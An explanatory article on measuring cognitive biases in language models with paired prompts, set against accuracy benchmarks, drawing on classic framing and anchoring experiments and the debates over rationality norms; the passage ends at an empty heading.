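# Testing language models for cognitive biases, compared with benchmarks of factual accuracy

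## How bias tests and accuracy benchmarks question a model

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers usually measure how much a model knows with an accuracy benchmark, a set of questions with an answer key, and report the share that the model gets right. To study cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which people's judgements depart from a rational standard, psychologists use pairs of questions. The two versions differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer, and the tester checks whether the answer changes. Researchers now test language models this way too, and call the two versions paired prompts.

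Both methods consist of questions and answers, but a benchmark score is a count of right answers, while a paired-prompt test measures the difference between two sets of answers. The tester can compute that difference even for a question that has no right answer.

### Why one prompt can get several answers

The prompt is the text that a tester sends to a model. It may be a bare question or include instructions, a list of options or a page of background. The model processes the prompt in small pieces called tokens (for Claude, a token averages about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*) and writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software makes a weighted random choice among them, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3,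 ten identical requests will produce about seven yeses and three noes.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should get identical replies, but often they don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. The lab traced the differences to how busy the server was, which changes how many requests it groups into a batch. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects how the sums are rounded. After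 the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

Such rounding differences matter little when one token is much more probable than the rest. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on several kinds of hardware and found it negligible for token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The unstable answers are therefore mostly those for which the model gave its top tokens similar probabilities.

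Many testers set the temperature to zero to keep results tidy, but this can distort what they measure. Evan Miller, whose warning *GYROval* (2026) cites, gives a true/false case in which lowering the temperature from one to zero raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. This happens if, for instance, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. The average chance, and so the expected score at temperature one, is then 2/3. At temperature zero the model always gives the more probable answer, which is correct on three questions in four.

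Testing at temperature zero distorts the results of paired prompts at least as much as it distorts benchmark scores. If a model picks one of two options with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under the other, it will seem to switch completely at temperature zero. A change from 0.95 to 0.55, four times as large, would not show at all.

Testers also cannot always turn randomness down. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do not accept temperature zero. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). It is safer to send each version of a question many times and average the answers.

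### How testers build and score a benchmark

To build an accuracy benchmark, the tester collects questions with checkable answers, writes the key, and decides in advance what counts as a match. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) uses a public question about a meeting that has moved to tomorrow, October 16, 1924. The model has to give today's date, and the answer in the key is October 15.

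Multiple-choice answers are easier to mark than free text because each is a single letter. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted free-text replies to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so that declining to guess did not count as a mistake. On mathematics problems, they treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Accuracy is then the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

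### Where paired prompts come from

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) described an effect they called anchoring, in which a previously mentioned number pulls people's estimates toward it. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each subject said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and the group that got 65 gave a median of 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

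In another experiment from the same article, two groups of high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, respectively. The correct answer is 40,320, so an answer key would show only that both groups were badly wrong. Comparing the groups shows that the estimates depended on which numbers came first.

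The best-known pair of this kind is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). University students were asked in classroom questionnaires to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people. They then chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read the programmes described in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of lives lost.

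| | Lives saved (152 students) | Lives lost (155 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programme | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | "400 people will die": 22% chose it |
| Risky programme | 1/3 probability that all 600 are saved, 2/3 that nobody is: 28% chose it | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 that all 600 do: 78% chose it |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means losing 400, and the two risky programmes are also equivalent, but support for the safe programme was 50 percentage points lower in the second group. The standard error for groups of this size is about five points, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. It became the standard example of a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Psychologists still argue over whether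 the two wordings mean the same thing.

Experimenters describe such pairs with terms from medical trials. The treatment is the version that contains the suspected trigger of a bias, and the control is the version without it. The shift is the average answer to the treatment minus the average answer to the control. For a numerical question, this is the difference between the average estimates, and for a choice, it is the difference between the shares of answers that picked a given option.

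The early experiments do not fit these labels perfectly. Both groups in the wheel-of-fortune experiment received an anchor, so the 20-point gap between them does not measure how far either anchor moved people from the estimate they would have given without one. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman added a control group of students who estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi without an anchor, then gave anchors to other students. The disease problem also has no neutral version, so a tester has to choose one of the two wordings as the control, and the choice affects only the sign of the shift.

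### One model, two separate conversations

Tversky and Kahneman gave the second version of the disease problem to a second group. Someone who had just chosen to save 200 people would probably recognise the 400 deaths in the second version, and might repeat the first choice to be consistent. Another problem in the 1981 article shows how much a visible comparison can matter. Of 150 people who faced two bets side by side, 73% chose a combination that was plainly worse than another available one. When Tversky and Kahneman added the bets together and offered the two combinations as single options, all 86 respondents chose the better one.

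Using separate groups of people prevents memory of one version from affecting answers to the other, but nobody answers both, so the experimenter never observes an individual being inconsistent. A tester can avoid this limitation with a model. A model's reply depends on its training and on the text in its context window, which Anthropic likens to a "working memory". A new conversation starts without the earlier exchange, unless the tester has switched on a feature that carries notes from one chat to the next. The tester can therefore give the same model each version in a separate conversation, so that neither version affects the answer to the other, and compare the answers question by question.

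A thousand replies from one model to one wording give a precise estimate of how that model responds to that wording. They provide little evidence about other models and none about other wordings, so repeated runs of a model are not a substitute for a crowd of respondents.

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early application of the method to language models. Jones and Steinhardt objected that benchmarks reveal which inputs a model gets wrong but not what kind of error it makes. They worked mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code. Their controls came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems in which a program counts as correct only if it passes every test. For the treatment, they placed an irrelevant, unfinished function before the problem. With one such function, Codex's accuracy fell from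 32.9% to 2.4%.

Longer prompts alone could have confused the model and lowered its accuracy, so Jones and Steinhardt also checked for the specific error they had predicted, which was copying a line from the irrelevant function. That line appeared in 91.7% of Codex's programs, against 1.4% without the treatment. Copying from irrelevant text therefore probably caused most of the failures, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

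### Equal accuracy, different answers

A hypothetical example shows how a model's answers can shift a lot without changing its accuracy. A tester has 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half and no for the other half. The tester asks a model all 100 questions under wording A, and again, in separate conversations, under wording B.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 50 "yes" questions | 45 | 25 |
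| Correct on the 50 "no" questions | 25 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Total "yes" answers | 45 + 25 = 70 | 25 + 5 = 30 |

The last row can be worked out from the mistakes. Under wording A, the model wrongly answers yes to 25 of the "no" questions, which brings its yeses to 70 when added to the 45 correct ones. Under wording B, it wrongly answers yes to only five. If A is the control, the shift is minus 40 percentage points. At least 40 answers have changed from yes to no, but 20 of those changes make a correct answer wrong and 20 make a wrong answer correct. A tester who compared only the two accuracy scores would conclude that the wording made no difference.

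Real models show the same cancelling. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 50 questions with known answers, then asked them again with different labels on the answer options. The model got 39 right both times, but eleven of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. When they sent the original prompt again, word for word, four answers changed, so relabelling cannot explain all eleven changes. Satla and Nagaraj picked this case afterwards as an illustration, and not every model is so unsteady. Across 13 model versions that they ran without setting a temperature, relabelling changed only 0.7 more answers per 100 than repeating the prompt did.

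Rewording whole questions has a similar effect. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. Accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but in the worst case the grade changed on about 23% of questions.

Changes like these are evidence of prompt sensitivity, which is any change in a model's answers caused by the prompt's wording, order or format. They don't always produce a shift in the average answer. If a new wording turned ten yeses into noes and ten noes into yeses, the average would stay the same, and a tester who measured only the shift would miss all twenty changes.

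## What makes an answer biased and not merely wrong

Psychologists use the word "bias" for many different things. In *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, Hahn and Harris (2014) traced the word through a century of research. Some researchers used it to mean systematic inaccuracy and others to mean any error, and they disagreed about whether biases were irrational, rational or neither. Tests of language models can produce four different findings that are called bias.

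| Finding | Example | What the tester needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | The model answers 110 | One reply and an answer key |
| Random variation | Identical requests bring 90 half the time and 110 the other half | Repeated runs of one prompt |
| A consistent lean in the errors | The model answers 110 every time, and overestimates similar quantities too | Many replies to many questions, and an answer key |
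| A shift caused by an irrelevant feature | The average answer is 80, but 95 if the prompt first mentions a large, unrelated number | Paired prompts, but no answer key |

### Lean and scatter

Statisticians reserve "bias" for the lean. In their usage, the bias of a method of estimation is its average answer minus the true value. To see how this relates to random variation, call the model's answer X, the true value t, and the model's long-run average answer E[X] (E stands for "expected value"). Any single error, X − t, is the sum of two parts: the distance of this answer from the model's own average, X − E[X], and the distance of that average from the truth, E[X] − t. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term. Averaged over many runs, the cross term is zero, because answers above the average balance those below it. This leaves

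E[(X − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X)

or, in words, expected squared error equals squared bias plus variance.

Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, while a model that answers 90 or 110 equally often has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an expected squared error of 100, but averaging repeated answers reduces only the second model's error. The average of a hundred replies from that model will be close to 100, while the first model's average will still be 110. Setting the temperature to zero can turn variance into bias. If the second model is very slightly more likely to answer 110 than 90, it will then answer 110 every time.

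A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Hahn and Harris illustrate this with the task of estimating, from a small sample, what share of a population will catch a disease. One estimate is the share of sick people in the sample, which is correct on average. Another adds one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy person to the sample first, which pulls the estimate toward one half. With a sample of ten and a true share of 30%, the plain estimate has a variance of 0.021, which is also its expected squared error because it has no bias. The adjusted estimate is 3.3 percentage points too high on average, but its variance is only 0.0146, so its expected squared error is 0.0157, about a quarter less. The plain estimate is more accurate when the true share is close to 0 or 1, but the adjusted estimate is more accurate when averaged over all possible shares.

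### A shift is not an error

Paired prompts measure a different quantity, the shift. In the same notation, it is

shift = E[answer | treatment] − E[answer | control]

where the vertical bar means "given". The true value does not appear in the formula. Suppose again that it is 100, that the control prompt brings an average answer of 80, and that a high anchor raises the average to 95. The shift is 15 points, and the error has fallen from 20 to 5. Someone who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, and someone who looked only at the shift would see anchoring. Both would be right. The model's estimate depends on a number that has nothing to do with the question, and here the dependence happened to help. If the true value were 60, the same anchor would have raised the error from 20 to 35.

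If both versions of a question have the same correct answer, a shift between their average answers means that at least one average is wrong by half the shift or more. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, two groups estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, and their median estimates were 25 and 45. Whatever the true percentage, at least one median was off by ten points or more, though the comparison alone cannot show which one.

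Philosophers have also struggled with the difference between a lean and a shift. In a 2022 book, Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. *Bias*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects with the case of a basketball referee. A defender who steps sideways into the path of the player with the ball commits a foul, but this referee always calls it against the attacker, whichever team is attacking. The errors are entirely systematic, but the reviewer considers the referee incompetent rather than biased because neither team benefits. Kelly acknowledges similar cases, such as a person who makes the same mistake in every long division, and accepts that his definition departs a little from ordinary usage. Swapping the teams' names would not shift this referee's calls, but checking the calls against an answer key would show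 a strong lean. A tester who reports lean and shift separately does not have to decide which one counts as bias.

### Matching the facts and fitting together

A lean or a shift in answers is a fault only if it violates a norm, a standard for what the answers ought to be. Norms of correspondence require an answer to match the facts, while norms of coherence require a set of answers to fit together, whatever the facts are. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance has broken a norm of coherence whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

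The best-known biases rest on different norms:

| Bias | Typical finding | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | People who say they are 90% sure are right about 75% of the time | Correspondence: confidence should match the share of correct answers |
| Availability | People overestimate how common a thing is if examples come easily to mind | Correspondence: estimates should match the counted frequency |
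| Anchoring | Estimates move toward an irrelevant number | Coherence for the shift, correspondence for the error in each estimate |
| Framing effect | Choices change when the same options are described differently | Coherence: the same options should get the same choice |
| Conjunction fallacy | People rate "A and B" as more probable than "A" alone | Coherence: a combination cannot be more probable than one of its parts |
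| Base-rate neglect | People give too little weight to how common something is in general | Coherence: Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence |

An answer can be wrong even when it follows correctly from what the person believes. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags. One bag was 60% red and 40% blue, and the other was the reverse. After eight red chips and four blue ones, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the mostly red bag at about 84%. People typically adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. When the experimenters asked them what samples such bags would produce, they expected a flatter distribution than the true one, as if the bags were more alike than they were. Someone who believed the split was 55 to 45 would be correct to arrive at 69%. Participants'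 probabilities were more consistent with their own beliefs about the bags than with the actual bags. Marking their answers against the correct probability would have shown that they were wrong, but not that much of the error came from their beliefs about the evidence and less from how they reasoned from it.

Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy, since a model can give coherent answers that are all false. But if its answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and a tester can establish this without knowing which.

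### Preferences and defaults

Many questions in bias tests ask for a choice and have no factual answer. One might offer $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $110. The gamble is worth $55 on average, but choosing the $50 is consistent with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. The theory requires people to maximise the average value that outcomes have for them, and a second $50 may be worth less to someone than the first. If value is the square root of the sum, for example, the certain $50 has a value of 7.1 and the gamble an average value of 5.2.

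A model that always takes the sure option is risk-averse, but a tester who calls this a bias must argue that the model ought to maximise money. That argument is plausible for a program that places thousands of small bets for a bank, and much less so for one that advises a tenant on next month's rent. Likewise, the 72% of students who chose the safe programme in the disease problem were not irrational to prefer safety. Tversky and Kahneman objected that the preference reversed when the wording changed.

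Favoring one answer can be correct even if accuracy is all that matters. Hahn and Harris show this with signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on noisy evidence. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a certain scan result is ten times as likely from a sick patient as from a healthy one. A doctor with what the theory calls an unbiased criterion picks whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more likely, and so diagnoses the disease. But only about 9% of patients with that result are sick, so a doctor who wants to be right as often as possible should say "healthy". The better choice can change when one error does more harm than the other. If missing a case does twenty times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the doctor should order the follow-up for everyone with that result.

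Demanding strong evidence before changing a working system is also sensible if most proposed changes make it worse or if mistakes are hard to undo. To call this preference for the status quo a bias, a tester needs to specify how often changes help and how much harm each kind of mistake does, then show that the model demands more evidence than those figures justify. Hahn and Harris observe that experiments rarely assess these quantities, and that even when experimenters fix them, participants may see the situation differently.

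### The dispute over the Linda problem

Psychologists argued for decades over who gets to choose the norm. Their standard example is the Linda problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. People read that Linda is single, outspoken and very bright, and that as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description cannot be more probable, but about 85% of people choose it. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda resembles a feminist much more than a bank teller.

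In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen, 2008; first published in 1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen challenged research that claims to find irrationality in human reasoning. He pointed out that the students who fail such tests go on to run the institutions of a modern civilisation. His deeper argument was that the rules of good reasoning have no authority beyond the intuitions of ordinary people. If so, experiments can reveal slips or confuse people with trick questions, but they cannot show that people's intuitions are irrational. The argument does not carry over easily to language models, since nobody treats a model's answers as the source of the standards it should meet.

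In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made a different objection, which does apply to models. He accused Kahneman and Tversky of picking a convenient statistical rule and then filling in a story, as though the story made no difference. A practising statistician instead starts from the content of a problem and the assumptions it justifies. In the Linda problem, Kahneman and Tversky needed "probable" to mean mathematical probability and "and" to mean the logical operator, but the dictionary also defines "probable" as "plausible". Gigerenzer cites studies in which 20 to 50% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and another 10 to 20% seemed to read the "and" as an if-then statement. People who read the options in these ways have answered a different question, so the conjunction rule does not apply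 to their answers.

Gigerenzer also argued that the laws of probability apply to statements about single events only in well-defined circumstances. Some statisticians, who hold the frequentist view, go further and define probability as a long-run frequency, so Linda, who either is a bank teller or is not, has no probability of being one. Gigerenzer noted that the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less when experimenters ask instead how many of a group of women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

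Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996) answered earlier versions of these criticisms, and Gigerenzer's article was a reply to it. They called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" and considered it far too permissive. They argued that someone who gives a probability of 0.99 to both an event and its opposite has made a mistake, even if the event can happen only once. The conjunction rule, in their view, needs no numbers or theory of probability, only the logical point that if "A and B" is true, then A is true. They added that most people would agree that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year. Gigerenzer replied that this appeal to the public's intuitions brought them close to Cohen. They also argued that the error was not merely verbal, because most participants preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather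 than a bank teller, even though the first bet can never win when the second loses.

Kahneman and Tversky also ran a new experiment to find out why questions about frequency reduced the error. Stanford students read that 1,000 women fit Linda's description and estimated how many belonged to certain groups. Of the 36 students who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule, giving a number for feminist bank tellers no higher than their number for bank tellers. Two other groups each saw only one of these categories, so nothing prompted them to compare the two, and the inconsistency returned. The 33 students who estimated bank tellers gave a median answer in the range 13 to 20, while the median answer of the 31 who estimated feminist bank tellers was "more than 50". Kahneman and Tversky concluded that asking for frequencies helps mainly by letting people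 notice that one group contains the other.

This result is hard to explain by how the students understood the words. They counted women, so the ambiguity of "probable" could not affect them, and those who saw only "bank tellers" had no second option that might lead them to read it as "bank tellers who are not feminists". Gigerenzer replied that no individual in such designs had been inconsistent, because nobody had judged both categories. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a drug trial can show one drug to be better than another even though no patient takes both. A test of a language model avoids this disagreement because the same model can answer both versions in separate conversations.

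Kahneman and Tversky had better evidence than Gigerenzer on the narrower question of whether people's judgements about Linda are inconsistent. But Gigerenzer's demand that experimenters justify each norm still stands, and it is more modest than Kahneman and Tversky suggested. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, he did not deny that there are norms for judgements about single cases, and objected only that psychologists had assumed them dogmatically.

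The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop argue in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that most of the dispute over human rationality was rhetoric, and that both sides accept that people reason well about some versions of a problem and badly about others. One of their examples is a question given to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be about one true positive and 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the Harvard group came close, and 45% said 95%. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem in terms of numbers of people, 76% of their participants got it right. The standard for a correct answer is the same in both versions, but the results differ so much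 that someone who saw only one would form a very one-sided view of human reasoning.

### What language-model studies inherited

If a tester copies the Linda problem into a prompt and marks "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as the error, the tester accepts three disputed assumptions: that the conjunction rule applies, that "probable" has its mathematical meaning, and that the model read the options as intended.

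A group of computer scientists and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig gave a tutorial on this problem at a conference in Rabat in March 2026. Hertwig had worked with Gigerenzer on the Linda problem in the 1990s. In *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of models often borrow one particular kind of experimental setup from psychology, along with its implications about human performance. They add that such studies often confuse cognitive effects with biases, and so overlook the possibility that an effect is useful.

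An effect here means a regular pattern in responses, which may or may not be a fault. For example, people find it easier to tell which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart. Psychologists call this the distance effect, and it breaks no rule of arithmetic. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, an early study of OpenAI's GPT-3, used the neutral term "effect". It reported the distance effect and several others in the model, but no anchoring. Testers lose nothing by using this term, and it leaves open whether a pattern is a defect until someone has argued for a norm it violates.

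### When a result counts as a bias

Five conditions follow from these arguments. A result that meets only some of them may still be worth reporting as an effect, as prompt sensitivity or as an ordinary error.

1. The tester names a norm and defends it for the question at hand. Gigerenzer (2001) complained that psychologists rarely do this and tend to impose norms without looking at the content of the problem. For a factual question, the defence may take one sentence. For a choice between a safe and a risky option, it has to cover the goals and costs of whoever will live with the outcome.

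2. The difference is larger than repetition alone would produce. If sending an identical prompt twice changes four answers in 50, a new wording that changes five is no evidence of anything.

3. The difference has a consistent direction, on average, over a stated and varied set of questions. Hahn and Harris stress that bias is a property of an average, so a few striking mistakes cannot establish it. A narrow set can also mislead. People who give too little weight to base rates will overreact to a positive test for a rare disease and be too hesitant about a common one. A tester who tried only rare diseases would report rashness, and one who tried only common diseases would report timidity. The difficulty of the questions matters as well. Kahneman and Tversky concede that overconfidence generally disappears or reverses on very easy questions, and that deliberately choosing hard or surprising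 ones can create a spurious appearance of it.

4. The feature that gives the bias its name is the one that causes the difference. Mina et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, re-examined a supposed preference of language models for answers made of common words. Some of the effects that earlier studies had put down to it came instead from the position of items in the prompt, with the first or last having more influence.

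5. The result survives tests of the most plausible innocent explanations. This requirement needs a limit, because, as the psychologist Lance Rips put it in a remark quoted in *Individual Differences in Reasoning*, "a determined skeptic can usually explain away" any apparent mistake in logic. A reasonable limit is to count only explanations that predict something a tester can check. The suggestion that "bank teller" means "bank teller who is not a feminist" qualifies, since it predicts that the error will vanish when people never see the two options together.

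Even a bias that meets all five conditions may be harmless. One leading explanation of the conjunction fallacy is that people average probabilities when they should multiply them. If Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist, any average of the two is above 5%, which violates the conjunction rule. But people rarely know such probabilities exactly, and multiplying rough guesses compounds their errors, while averaging dampens them. In computer simulations that Hahn and Harris cite, averaging performed remarkably well when the probabilities were only approximately known. To show that a bias is harmful, a tester has to measure its effect on accuracy or outcomes in conditions like those in which people will use the model.

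## Whether logically equivalent wordings carry the same information

A framing test works only if its two prompts give the reader the same information. Testers usually defend this assumption by pointing out that the wordings are logically equivalent, meaning that each is true exactly when the other is. If 20% of patients die within five years of starting a treatment, 80% survive, so a "20% mortality rate" and an "80% survival rate" describe the same outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman held that any theory of rational choice must require equivalent descriptions to lead to the same decision, a principle known as description invariance. By that standard, a patient who accepts the treatment under one description and refuses it under the other has made an error.

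The main objection to treating logically equivalent wordings as interchangeable is that a speaker's choice of words is itself evidence. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) called two descriptions information equivalent if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. They argued that only information-equivalent descriptions have to lead to the same decision. They used the term information leakage for cases where the choice of words does allow such an inference. A pair of prompts that leaks information is not a controlled comparison, because the two versions differ in something that ought to affect the answer.

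### The half-full glass

Suppose a glass contains exactly half of what it can hold. A listener who cannot see it wants to know whether it started out empty or full, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that speakers call such a glass "half full" 70% of the time when it started empty and 30% of the time when it started full. Of 100 glasses, 50 started empty, and 35 of those get the description "half full". The other 50 started full, and 15 of those get it. So 35 of the 50 glasses that speakers call "half full" started empty. In Bayes' rule:

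P(started empty | "half full") = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

Hearing "half full" should raise the listener's probability that the glass started empty from 50% to 70%. By the same calculation, "half empty" should lower it to 30%. The two phrases are logically equivalent, but they justify probabilities 40 percentage points apart. A listener who answered 50% both times would look consistent in a paired test but would be ignoring the evidence in the wording.

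The size of the justified shift depends on what the listener already knows and on how the speaker picks the words:

| Situation | Started empty, after "half full" | Started empty, after "half empty" | Justified shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener considers both starts equally likely | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| The listener is already 90% sure that the glass started empty | 95% | 79% | 16 points |
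| The listener saw that the glass started empty | 100% | 100% | none |
| The listener considers both starts equally likely, and the speaker tosses a coin to pick the phrase | 50% | 50% | none |

The same reasoning applies beyond the example of glasses. If speakers use description A more often when some background condition holds than when it does not, then A is evidence for the condition and the alternative description is evidence against it. This extra information matters to a test whenever the condition is relevant to the test question.

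Logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. Whatever follows from one statement also follows from the other, but a rational person may still treat them differently, because the choice of wording can itself be informative. A participant told that a glass is half full learns that someone called it half full, which is not equivalent to someone's having called it half empty. *Framing Effects*, a reference entry by Sher and McKenzie, criticizes researchers for interpreting their results as if they had surgically implanted a description in the subject's brain. It also identifies a difficulty for testers, who can usually settle logical equivalence by looking at the two sentences but need experiments on speakers to settle information equivalence, because it depends on how people talk.

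### How speakers choose a description

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe several such experiments. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die six times. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, some toward the rarer colour, so that unexpected results were common. When black and white came up three times each, 83% of the participants whose die had only one black side reported that it "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Participants tended to name the colour that had come up more often than they had reason to expect.

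If a listener considers the two kinds of die equally likely, the report about black raises the probability that black was the rare colour to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. The invented figures for the glass were therefore plausible.

Another experiment tested listeners by giving each participant a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other, then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After pouring, both glasses fitted either description, but participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. The same happened with quarter-full and three-quarters-full cups. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, so they probably picked up the hint without thinking about it.

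A choice of words can also reveal the speaker's opinion. Participants in a third experiment read about a research team and then described it to a hypothetical supervisor. In one version the researchers were leaders in their fields with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, and in the other they were utterly incompetent. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants were much more likely to report it as a success rate for the impressive team and as a failure rate for the terrible one. A supervisor who thinks better of a team after hearing its success rate is therefore responding to real information about the speaker's opinion.

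By the same reasoning, someone who does not know how many patients usually survive the medical treatment should find "20% mortality" more worrying than "80% survival", because speakers tend to mention deaths when deaths are more common than usual. These experiments establish which way rational listeners should shift their judgment but not how far, so a framing effect in the right direction could still be much too large.

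### Whether the inference produces the effect

People might draw these inferences and still choose for some other reason. The older explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations and "fat" has unpleasant ones, so people rate beef described as "75% lean" higher than beef described as "25% fat". This would be a bias, because the pleasantness of a word has no bearing on the quality of the meat.

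In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) measured what readers inferred from a wording separately from how they rated the player it described. Students imagined recruiting for a college basketball team and read about a high-school player who either "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60%". On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read "made" valued the player at 4.93 on average, and those who read "missed" at 3.42. Other students read the same descriptions but, instead of rating the player, estimated how a typical player performs. Their estimates averaged 42% of shots made after reading "made" and 49% after "missed".

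The experimenters then gave each estimate to a new student as background information. These students all read that the player had made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, so the wording could not affect them. Their ratings still averaged 5.50 if the estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed". This gap of 1.04 points is about two-thirds of the original 1.51, and the two gaps did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Inference alone can therefore produce a framing effect. It may have had more influence here than usual, because the new students read the estimate as a stated fact, while ordinary readers have only a vague impression.

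If inference is the cause, people who already know what is typical should be affected less, as in the second row of the table above. In a second experiment, 364 people rated a player who "made 60%" or "missed 40%" of his free throws, then took a six-question quiz about professional basketball. According to the fitted model, the wording moved ratings by 2.27 points among people with no correct answers, but by only 0.56 among those with a perfect score. For a medical treatment, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the figures were 2.46 and 2.38. Association does not easily explain why expertise would reduce the effect only in a person's own field. However, an unplanned analysis found the predicted pattern only among women. Men showed no framing effect in the basketball question, whatever their score.

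If logically equivalent wordings carry different information, people who are better at noticing what a sentence implies should show stronger framing effects. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which says the two groups are equal but makes boys the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a report on the equal performance of girls and boys, written with either girls or boys as the standard, and then said which group was naturally more skilled. A separate test, using invented peoples, measured how well they detected such implications. Participants who chose the group used as the standard averaged 80% on that test, while those who chose the other group averaged 70%.

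Participants also copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who did not cite the comparative sentences, 77% named boys after reading that girls are as good as boys, compared with 35% after reading that boys are as good as girls. The gap was smaller among those who did cite them, at 51% compared with 29%. A second experiment found no such reduction for groups without a stereotype, such as Montanans and Wyomingites, which suggests that some readers notice the implication and reject it.

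This result supports Sher and McKenzie's account of how framing works, but it also shows a limit to their defence of framing. The reader may be right that someone who writes "girls are as good as boys" thinks of boys as the standard. But how much this reveals about mathematical ability depends on what the writer knows. It does not show that boys are better at mathematics, and the report presented evidence that they are not.

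### "200 people" or "at least 200 people"

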